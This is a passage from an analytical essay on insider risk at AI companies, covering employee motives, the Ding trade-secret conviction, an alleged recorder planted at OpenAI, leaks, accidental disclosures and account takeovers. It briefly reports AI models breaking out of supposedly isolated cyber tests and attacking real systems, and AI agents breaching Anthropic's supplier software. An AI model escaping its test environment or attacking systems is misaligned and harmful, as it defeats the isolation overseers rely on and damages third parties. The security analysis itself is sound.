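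Saudi officials wanted information that ordinary Twitter employees could access, so they didn't need the company's most valuable technology or its most senior engineers. AI companies hold comparable information in their users' conversations. Alzabarah's flight also shows a limit of accountability, because a government that recruits an insider can offer him refuge when his employer finds out.

### Money and job offers

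Large shareholdings make AI staff unusually expensive to bribe. Suppose an employee would lose $5 million in shares and future pay if caught, and sees a 20% chance of being caught. The expected loss is $1 million, so an employee who considered only money would refuse the roughly $240,000 that prosecutors said Abouammo received. But $1 million is very little to a government that wants a frontier model. The deterrent also weakens once an employee has sold the shares, and it is weak for contractors, who may own none.

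People don't weigh betrayal carefully. In the sabotage cases, 85% of the attackers hadn't considered how severe the consequences might be. Ames's remark about failure suggests that an engineer with $2 million can feel poor beside colleagues who joined two years earlier and have $50 million.

A rival can lawfully hire an engineer for what he knows, without bribing him. The danger is that he may also take documents, perhaps because he wrote them and thinks of them as his. Such thefts can look like espionage even when espionage can't be proved. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that a federal judge acquitted a former Google engineer of espionage charges but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets in a scheme the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

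Recruiters can also hide who will receive the information. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo, who was working for a Chinese contact, befriended the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, paid for his gambling trips and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan. An AI researcher who would never knowingly help a foreign intelligence service might still take a generous consulting fee from a friend who secretly works for one.

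### Beliefs about AI

Few industries employ so many people who think their own product might be catastrophic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe the disagreements at both companies. Many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problems can be fixed, and others think the companies should stop training new models. Several fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

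Almost all of these people will keep doing their jobs, argue with their managers or leave. But strong beliefs could lead a few to betray their employer in very different ways. Someone who thinks the next model will end the world might sabotage its training, while someone who thinks no company should control such power might publish the weights. An employee who wants a particular country to win the AI race might secretly give it the weights.

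Owning shares does little to restrain an insider who acts out of ideology, and searches for debt or unexplained wealth won't find one. Ana Montes and Kim Philby both spied for years without being paid, and their agencies kept promoting them. Burkett notes that counterintelligence officers fear ideological spies more than those who want money. But screening employees for their opinions would be a poor response, because a company that hired only people untroubled by its work would lose many of those most likely to notice a dangerous model.

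### Pressure through relatives

A government can threaten an employee's parents with prison or the loss of a job, passport or medical treatment. It can also offer help, which may be harder to recognise as pressure. If the account of Alzabarah's note is right, he was asking for a favour for his father, and an official who can grant such a favour can usually also refuse it.

An employee's exposure to government pressure depends on what the government is willing to do and whom it can reach. Two engineers with the same passport can differ in exposure if one has parents abroad and the other's whole family lives in California. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to exposure. Abouammo, for example, was a US citizen.

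Coercion looks rare in the PERSEREC figures, where it was nobody's main motive after 1980. Burkett says that coerced agents tend to be resentful and do as little as they can get away with. But the figures may understate the risk to AI companies, because government vetting can exclude people with vulnerable relatives abroad before they reach any secrets, while AI companies recruit worldwide. Even a resentful agent who would make a poor long-term source could also copy a file once, and that could be enough.

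Companies can help most by making it safe for employees to report attempts to recruit or coerce them. An employee who expects to lose her access or visa sponsorship if she reports a threat to her brother has a strong reason to keep quiet. Legal help and a promise that reporting won't damage her career would probably prevent more harm than another background check.

### Status, rivalry and grievance

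In a small field, people know who got the credit for a result and who didn't. They also compete within the company for computing power and places on the team building the next model. A researcher whose project has just been cancelled may be drawn to a rival that offers him the title of chief scientist, and he may want to impress his new employer by bringing confidential work with him. Ingratiation also matters, since many researchers have friends at competing companies and can reveal a lot over dinner without feeling that they have betrayed anyone.

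Access tiers limit what a disloyal employee can do, but they can also cause resentment. CERT's cases of unmet expectations included reduced responsibilities and new restrictions on computer use, and a researcher who loses access to the newest model may take it as a demotion. This is a reason to explain the rules before people join a project and to remove access politely, but it hardly justifies leaving 5,000 people with permissions that 50 need.

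### Dissent is different from betrayal

Insiders betray an employer by exploiting their trusted access. The people who resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI over safety in autumn 2026 gave up their access and said openly why they were leaving. Public criticism may embarrass a former employer, but it doesn't give anyone else the company's models.

Lawful whistleblowing is harder to classify because it can involve confidential information. It differs from leaking mainly in who receives the information and how much is disclosed. An employee who shows a regulator the three documents that bear on a danger is using a channel the law provides, while one who posts the whole research archive online is not, even if both acted out of the same worry. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Engineers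 in other jobs must rely on more general whistleblower law.

The boundary isn't always clear. Some of the people who spoke to Mills were presumably breaking confidentiality rules, but most readers still wouldn't group them with Ames. PERSEREC's sample includes both leakers and spies, so its figures for divided loyalties include some people who thought they were serving the public.

Companies have a practical reason to distinguish dissent from sabotage. In the sabotage study, 58% of the attackers had voiced grievances, hostility or an interest in causing harm, so a security team might treat complaints as a warning sign. But if staff think complaining will put them on a watch list, they will stop, and managers will hear less about both unsafe models and angry colleagues. Dissenters may also be the people most willing to report misconduct by the company's leaders.

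### Which motives could lead to misuse

| Motive | Most likely act | How it could lead to misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Selling secrets, weights or access | Running profitable cyberattacks or fraud with an internal model |
| Belief | Leaking documents or publishing weights | Using agents to sabotage training; in very rare cases, attempting mass harm |
| Coercion | Handing over whatever a government demands | Planting a backdoor or attacking a target for that government |
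| Ego or friendship | Taking work to a rival, or telling a friend too much | Secretly making a model favour its creator |
| Grievance | Deleting or corrupting the employer's systems | Having an agent write damage that is hard to find |

Most of these motives tend to lead to theft, leaking or sabotage rather than mass harm, which supports the trusted-insider argument as it applies to catastrophic misuse by the staff themselves. Internal agents may make grievance in particular more dangerous. In 61% of the CERT cases, the attackers used only fairly simple methods, and a capable coding agent could give the same people much better ones.

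Theft can still end in misuse even when the thief intends no mass harm, because nobody can tell from a thief's motives what the next owner of the weights will do with them. Suppose the people who can copy a model's weights are a hundred times as likely to steal them as to attempt mass harm. If more than one stolen model in a hundred reached someone who would use it to attempt mass harm, theft would be the more likely route to such an attempt.

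## Thefts and leaks by employees of AI companies

The best-known cases at AI companies mostly involve employees stealing secrets, talking to reporters or allegedly spying on executives. Only one of the cases below, at Google, has ended in a criminal conviction. A second defendant, in a case at OpenAI, is awaiting trial. xAI has made its accusations in civil lawsuits, and no court has ruled on them yet.

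### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. He worked on software that helps graphics chips run efficiently in Google's data centres, and his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it.

The Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes how Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This helped him get past a system that monitored transfers out of Google's network. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 files about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of those chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

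Three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. He spent almost five months in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money, and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. According to the indictment, he did not tell Google about either company.

Google did not find Ding's earlier uploads when it first questioned him. On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and a Google investigator questioned him within six days. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December, according to The Wire China, someone tipped off Google's security staff about a pitch he had given to investors in Beijing. The staff checked the activity logs from his laptop and found the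 earlier uploads, the first of which were 19 months old.

Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China. Prosecutors alleged that Ding allowed this so that he would appear to be at work. The colleague helped to hide his absence instead of reporting it, perhaps without knowing why Ding wanted it hidden.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Evidence at trial showed that he stole more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

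Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026)). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the Beijing firm that had backed Zhisuan (China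 Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

Law360 reported that the judge thought the theft disorganised and feeble. That makes it more worrying that it went unnoticed for 19 months, even though Google logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to staff whose jobs required them and had analysts looking for suspicious behaviour. A more careful thief who stayed away from investor conferences might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

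### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for a few days at most, but could not examine the recordings because the memory card was encrypted. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025. The Department of Justice announced in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI has fired him.

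Most of what follows is the prosecution's account, which no court has tested and which TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) summarises. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the meeting room, which he had no permission to enter, and on 5 October he allegedly went in and looked behind the television. That day security staff searched a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet and a second recorder. When he collected the bag from lost property, he reported a credit card, about $500 and two AirPods missing but didn't mention the recorder, which security had kept.

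The allegations include two uses of AI tools. According to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026), the FBI believes that Alfozan used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to build the recorder, with questions about continuous recording, live listening and encryption. He also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up executives' whereabouts, meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing cited by AsiaOne, he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which company officials would probably attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

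If these allegations are true, the employee needed only a chatbot account outside work for the technical part of the plan. The employee tool was useful because it could search OpenAI's documents. An insider without it would have had to ask colleagues or read through files, and a product engineer asking who was flying to Riyadh might have attracted attention. So a company that measures uplift only by how intelligent its internal models are will miss how much they help an insider find information quickly. But the searches also left records, which prosecutors are now using as evidence. OpenAI says its own AI models helped it identify the employee.

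Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single count, which carries up to five years in prison, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report citing The Wall Street Journal. His lawyer had called the arrest a surprise and said he was proud to work at OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*).

It is unclear whether he was working for anyone else. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government originally paid for his family's one-way tickets home and that a member of the Saudi military rebooked his wife and son after their flight was cancelled. The defence says that this man is her sister's husband and that she left because of a visa problem. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, which Judge Alex Tse called "problematic".

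Tse nevertheless released Alfozan on a $1 million bond on 24 November, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said in its request for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

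OpenAI says it has no indication that anyone improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. Recordings of executives could still have been valuable, since the executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, products and dealings with governments.

### xAI's lawsuits

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files to his own devices after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. According to xAI, its security staff discovered the copying within weeks, and he admitted to it when they confronted him. xAI said it later found more of its material that he had not disclosed. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

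If xAI's account is right, the engineer had sold much of his stake by the time he copied the files, so his shares no longer gave him much reason to stay loyal.

xAI sued OpenAI itself the following month, accusing it of hiring several xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint but gave xAI permission to file a revised one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged its new recruits to steal or had used what they took. That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it did not clear the former employees.

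These suits are weaker evidence than Ding's conviction, because xAI competes with OpenAI for staff and a public accusation may discourage other engineers from leaving even if xAI loses in court. But the suits suggest that theft by people changing jobs is an ordinary risk in the industry, and that it can happen without a foreign government's involvement.

### Leaks to the press

Staff give confidential information to journalists far more often than they are caught stealing files. The Mills report on Anthropic and OpenAI drew on more than two dozen sources, and the Reuters report on OpenAI's security drew on five. Some former employees said they were not surprised by the discovery of the recorder. Some of these sources had left their companies, and some may not have broken any rules.

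Companies sometimes identify leakers. In February 2025 Meta, which also develops large AI models, said it had fired about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company. That was roughly one in 3,700 of its approximately 74,000 staff. The true number of leakers was probably many times higher, since a single article about two much smaller companies had more than 20 sources.

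People can disagree about what counts as a leak. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He has said he shared a planning document about AI safety with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. If his account is right, many academics would consider this sharing ordinary professional behaviour.

Press leaks are weak evidence of whether staff would misuse a model, because most people who talk to a reporter think they are helping the public or at least doing it no harm. But the leaks show that a confidentiality agreement and the threat of dismissal don't stop people who think they have a good reason. An employee who wanted to publish a model's weights to benefit humanity might reason the same way, though copying the weights would be much harder than talking to a reporter.

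### How the companies found out

| Case | Access used | Time before the company noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's uploads, 2022–2023 | Documents he needed for his job | About 19 months from the first upload | A tip, followed by a check of his laptop's logs |
| Ding's upload, December 2023 | The same | Six days or less | Google detected the transfer |
| Alfozan (alleged) | The office and employee search tools | A few days for the recorder | Staff found the device |
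| xAI engineer (alleged) | Files he worked with | Weeks | xAI's security staff |

None of these people is alleged to have broken into a computer system. Ding was authorised to read the documents he stole, and Alfozan allegedly searched with tools OpenAI had given its staff. Rules that keep out unauthorised users would not have prevented either act.

The table also over-represents cases that are easy to detect. Companies are more likely to check someone who has resigned or joined a competitor, and a cleaner could find a recorder behind a television. Someone who copies documents and stays in the job for another five years gives investigators much less reason to look. Google already had records of Ding's uploads and had questioned him about copying files, but its staff found the uploads only after a tip about his other company.

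Ding uploaded files for more than 11 months, which weakens the argument that slow misuse, such as work on a biological weapon, leaves time to notice. The extra time helps a company catch misuse only if somebody is checking the right records.

### Whether an insider has misused an unreleased model

No employee in these cases is accused of using an unreleased model to harm the public. Ding took designs for the computers that train models. The OpenAI case comes closer because it includes the alleged misuse of an internal AI tool. But the published allegations don't include a claim that an unreleased model powered the tool, and the targets were the company's own executives.

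The closest precedent for harm to the public involves Grok, which was already on sale. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation and evaded its code review. As with the earlier instruction about Musk and Trump, one person with permission to edit a few lines of text could change what a model told millions of people. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and absurd, but the public would not have seen the effects of a subtler change to an internal model.

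Ding's case shows how long an employee can break the rules at a well-defended company, so it helps in estimating s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. It shouldn't raise estimates of how many AI engineers want to hurt strangers.

### Two readings of a short record

One explanation for the small number of public cases is that AI staff are trustworthy. Thousands of people have had access to valuable secrets for several years, and rivals and foreign governments have strong reasons to recruit them, yet only a handful of serious cases are public. Companies have also been willing to act on the cases they found. Google cooperated with the FBI, OpenAI called the FBI in, and xAI went to court. The press leaks support this explanation too, because employees who tell reporters about internal arguments would probably not keep quiet about a colleague who had tried to build a weapon.

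The other explanation is that companies miss most cases and keep quiet about many they find. Suing a thief means describing in public how the theft happened, and a company preparing to sell shares has reason to fire the employee quietly instead. Under California's SB 53, companies don't have to report even the theft of model weights unless someone is hurt. A case of misuse might also be known only to a few people in security and legal departments, who probably talk less than researchers do.

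A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice between them:

Known cases = Y × p × d × q

Y is the number of people with access multiplied by the years they had it, p is again each person's yearly chance of a given act, d is the chance that the company discovers it, and q is the chance that a discovered case becomes public. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 20,000 people across the industry have had access to valuable secrets for three years, so Y is 60,000, and three thefts are publicly known.

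| | Companies find and publicise every theft | Companies find half and publicise a tenth of those |
|---|---|---|
| Actual thefts | 3 | 60 |
| Yearly chance per person | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected at a company with 5,300 insiders | One every four years or so | About five a year |

The public record is consistent with both columns, but for theft the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. Google missed a clumsy thief for 19 months, and Meta's count of leakers looks far too low. It would be surprising if the industry had caught and publicised nearly all the other thieves and leakers.

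For misuse of an unreleased model, the record supports the trusted-insider argument a little better. A company may not notice that a document has been stolen, because it still has the original, but a successful attack that killed many people would be obvious. Investigators still might not trace the attack to an internal model, particularly if it were a cyberattack that looked like many others. Attempts that failed or did only modest damage could easily stay hidden. An employee asking a helpful-only model for help with a weapon might look just like a colleague running a safety test.

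Even if no insider had been publicly linked to such an attempt in those 60,000 person-years, the true rate could be as high as one attempt per 20,000 people per year (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), assuming every attempt became public. At that rate, a company with 1,000 users would expect one attempt every 20 years. If only one in 20 attempts became public, the true rate could be as high as one per 1,000 people per year, and the same company would expect up to one attempt a year.

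Companies could narrow that range by measuring d. Without warning the security team, they could ask a few employees to copy marked but harmless files, or to send an internal model a series of suspicious requests. If the team caught only three of ten such tests, having found no real cases would be very weak evidence that none had occurred.

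## Mistakes by honest employees

An employee who publishes a confidential file by accident does as much damage as one who publishes it on purpose. Security specialists call someone who causes harm by mistake or carelessness a "negligent insider", although some of these people only forgot one step of a routine job. A company can't use vetting to predict which employees will forget a step.

Having few users also protects a company much less against accidents than against malice, because accidents depend on the number of tasks rather than the number of people. Few people ever seriously consider betraying an employer, but every task is a chance to make a mistake. Suppose 1,000 employees each start 20 agent tasks a day, 250 days a year. If one in a million of those 5 million tasks includes a serious mistake that nobody catches, the company has five serious accidents a year. Halving the number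 of employees doesn't help if the remaining ones start twice as many tasks.

### What the breach statistics count

The two best-known yearly studies are Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* and Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks*. Their headline percentages differ greatly because the studies count different things.

| | Verizon | Ponemon Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, October 2024 to November 2025 | 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, 2025 |
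| What counts | Confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised | Damage by an insider, or by someone using an insider's stolen login, to core data, networks or systems |
| Honest mistakes | 8% of all breaches | 53% of insider incidents |
| Deliberate acts by insiders | 3% of all breaches | 27% of insider incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Mostly outside attacks | 20% of insider incidents |
| Who is behind it | Verizon, a telecoms company that also investigates breaches, with data from almost 100 contributors | Ponemon Institute, with the security vendor DTEX as sponsor |

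The two studies have similar results when outsiders are excluded. Verizon recorded 1,750 breaches from mistakes and 766 from misuse, so mistakes account for 70% of the combined total. Ponemon Institute's equivalent figure is 66%.

Even that probably understates the share of people who meant no harm. Verizon's "misuse" category covers any use of access that the employer did not intend, and convenience was a motive in 60% of those breaches. A typical case is someone who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. If that 60% applies to all 766 breaches, well-meaning people caused about 88% of the combined total.

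Deliberate acts are probably more common than either study suggests, because thieves try to avoid being noticed, while someone who sends a file to the wrong person may hear about it within minutes. Every organisation in the Ponemon sample had suffered at least one serious insider incident, so the study can't show how often an ordinary company has one. DTEX sells products for managing insider risk and benefits if the problem looks expensive, though it has less obvious reason to care what share of incidents are careless or malicious.

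Negligence's share of incidents can differ from its share of damage, but the two match in the Ponemon study because a negligent incident cost $747,107 on average and a malicious one $742,125. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* puts negligence's share of the cost at 53%. These figures cover only the organisation's own costs, such as investigation, containment and lost working time. They leave out harm to anyone else, which is most of what matters if a company loses control of a frontier model.

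Mistakes and misuse also expose different kinds of data. Among the breaches Verizon recorded, 98% of those caused by mistakes involved personal data, while 27% of those caused by misuse involved secrets. If an AI company had nine misaddressed emails and one theft of model weights in a year, 90% of its insider incidents would be honest mistakes, but the theft would have caused nearly all of the damage.

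### Accidental disclosures at Anthropic

Anthropic had two accidents within a week in March 2026. In the first, staff left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone who knew how to request them, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. The system that stores material for Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Many of the files were discarded images and logos. Others described a private retreat for chief executives and the unreleased Claude Mythos, which is how the public learned that the model existed. Anthropic secured the files on 26 March, the day Nolan's magazine, Fortune, told the company about them. It is unclear how long they had been open. Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring the system and said its AI tools had played no part.

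On 31 March Anthropic released a version of its coding tool, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the original source code. The code had nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to The Hacker News (2026). This software surrounds the model and tells it how to use other tools. The leak included no model weights or customer data. Anthropic withdrew the release, but within hours other people had copied the code to several public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

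Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of the same tool had exposed its code in February 2025. A security researcher told her that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, but its account is hardly more comforting, because it means the code got out even with the safeguards in place.

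Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, traced the leak to a manual step in the release process. He said such errors are "never an individual's fault" and that his team had already improved the automation, according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* quotes him as wanting "more automation and claude checking the results" rather than extra procedure. Automation is a reasonable answer to a forgotten step, since a script runs every step each time, but an error in the script will recur in every release until somebody notices.

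The blogger attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, takes the company's lapses that spring as a sign of "a low baseline security posture" and wants companies to start by tightening security around internal models. The two March leaks are fairly weak evidence about how well the weights are protected, since a company would normally keep weights on separate, better-guarded systems. The software setting that left Anthropic's contractors without biological-weapons filters for eleven months is more relevant, because it changed the safeguards on the models themselves. Only people at Anthropic and its vendors could have noticed the missing filters, whereas anyone could find the half a million lines of code on a public site.

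### Mistakes in running internal models

Some mistakes arise only, or mainly, because people work with AI. The simplest is pasting secret information into an AI tool. According to Verizon, source code is the material that employees most often send to outside AI tools against company policy, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents. Staff at an AI company have less reason to use a rival's chatbot, since they have their own. But an engineer who pastes a password into an internal agent's instructions gives the agent access to everything the password opens, and leaves a copy that anyone with access to the logs can read.

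Another mistake is to give an agent more access than its task needs. Letting the agent use the employee's own permissions is easiest, because to grant fewer she has to predict which files and systems it will need. If she grants too few, the agent stops halfway through the job. Verizon calls choosing minimal permissions in large cloud systems an "almost impossible task" under ordinary time pressure. In suppliers' cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions were still there after almost eight months. Excessive permissions can cause harm later, for example if an agent misunderstands a request to tidy up a test folder and deletes the live database.

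People also approve an agent's work without reading it, often for understandable reasons. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. On average, the first harmful request will arrive after 100 working days. Until then, reading each request for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes a day and catch nothing harmful, so the user gets into the habit of approving them. A company can make careful reading more realistic by having the agent ask for approval only when an action would be hard to undo.

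Choosing the wrong model is a risk specific to AI developers. Besides helpful-only versions, they keep model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave for study. An employee could accidentally use one of these for an ordinary task by making a wrong entry in a settings file. The controls Anthropic is building for agents with weaker safeguards should make this less likely.

Finally, a test may be less isolated than the people running it believe. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the test environment (statement quoted in Willison, 2026). Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, later described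 what appears to be the same fault. He said that nobody had configured the isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026).

At Anthropic, people had left the internet connection open, whereas in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI had given its models no direct internet access and they found their own way out (OpenAI, 2026). How Anthropic's models behaved online is a separate matter, but without the human mistake they would have had no real systems to attack. By late August, AI companies and security firms were reconsidering how to run such tests, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

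### Whether experts make fewer mistakes

Defenders of the trusted-insider argument can reply that these figures describe ordinary offices, and that AI researchers know better than to paste a password into a prompt or connect a dangerous test to the internet. This reply has some merit, since expertise should prevent mistakes that come from ignorance.

The lapses at Anthropic don't seem to have come from ignorance. The people who publish Claude Code know how to package software, but somebody still missed a step. Two firms that specialise in AI testing surely understood why a test should be offline, but they misunderstood each other about whether this one was. Knowledge does little to prevent such slips, and long practice can make them more likely, because people stop paying attention to a job they have done many times.

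Verizon lists developers and system administrators, along with ordinary users, as the people who most often cause breaches by mistake. We can't say that the first two groups make more mistakes per person, because we don't know how many people in each group the organisations employ. But developers and administrators tend to have access to more data, so one of their mistakes can expose more of it.

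The best evidence on haste and trust in automation comes from an investigation by Anthropic. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for similar cases and found three. There were too many transcripts to read and the company wanted to publish quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. In its later assessment, Anthropic said the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The investigators were specialists looking for exactly this problem and were about to publish their findings, yet they trusted an incomplete search. Still, a quick disclosure probably did more good than a perfect one a month later, and they corrected the record themselves.

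A journalist told Anthropic about the website files, an outside researcher found the source code, and the company checked its tests only after a competitor's announcement, so staff expertise did not first bring these lapses to light either. Skilled staff may well make fewer mistakes per task, but with agents they also complete far more tasks. At the rates in the earlier example, users who made half as many serious mistakes per task while running ten times as many tasks would have 25 accidents a year instead of five.

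Safer defaults are likely to help more than asking skilled people to be careful. A website system can keep new files private until someone chooses to publish them, and an agent can start with access only to the folder it is working in. Before each test, a short program could try to load an outside web page and cancel the test if the page loads.

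## Outsiders who take over insiders' accounts

A spy can take over the account of even a loyal and careful engineer. Computer systems let in anyone whose password and device look right, so the spy can then read, run or copy whatever the engineer could. Security specialists call such an employee a compromised insider.

Background checks can't predict whose account an outsider will take over, so an honest workforce doesn't make this risk small. The formula for the chance of at least one betrayal works for takeovers too. If an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over any given account in a year, a company with 5,300 loyal employees has a 99.5% chance of losing control of at least one account, and a team of 50 has a 5% chance. Restricting access to a small group therefore reduces this risk too, unless an intruder can use an ordinary account to reach a more powerful one.

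### How outsiders get in

The most familiar route is a deceptive message, such as an email that seems to come from the IT department and asks for a login. The sender can try hundreds of people and needs to fool only one. If each recipient has a 1% chance of falling for it, a message to 300 people has a 95% chance of fooling at least one. Experts may be harder to fool, but even if each has only a 0.25% chance of falling for it, the chance of fooling at least one of 300 is 53%.

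An intruder can also take over an account without the password. After someone signs in, the website stores a small piece of data in her browser so that she doesn't have to sign in again on every page. Malicious software on her laptop can copy this session data, and the thief may then look to the website like a user who has already passed every sign-in check.

A third way in is through suppliers. Companies connect suppliers' software to their own systems and give it standing permission to read calendars, messages or customer records. Someone who breaks into that software can use the permission without fooling any employee. An outsider can also apply for a job under someone else's name and receive a genuine account on the first day.

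Stolen logins caused a fifth of the insider incidents in the Ponemon Institute's 2026 study. Verizon, which counts breaches of every kind, found in its 2025 report that attackers started with stolen credentials in 22% of breaches and with a software flaw in 20%. Flaws may well matter more now, because AI models have become good at finding them. According to attacksurfaceai, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. Two intrusions at AI companies, both made public this autumn, began with flaws in suppliers' software.

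### The Cathedral intrusion

Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded the security start-up Cathedral this year. In October 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to test its security and report what they find.

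The agents exploited commercial software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic said the systems also held contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of The Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic said the agents did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

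Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). The two versions are compatible if the 12 hours cover only the attempt that worked. In that case, Anthropic's own software held up fairly well, and the weak point was software it had bought and connected.

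The companies disagree more about what the intrusion means. Cathedral's draft report described a severe mismatch between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

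Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at The Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. But he also called the risk of connecting outside applications a huge problem for everyone, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). That seems fair. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had already criticised it for relying on ordinary commercial software while developing a dangerous technology.

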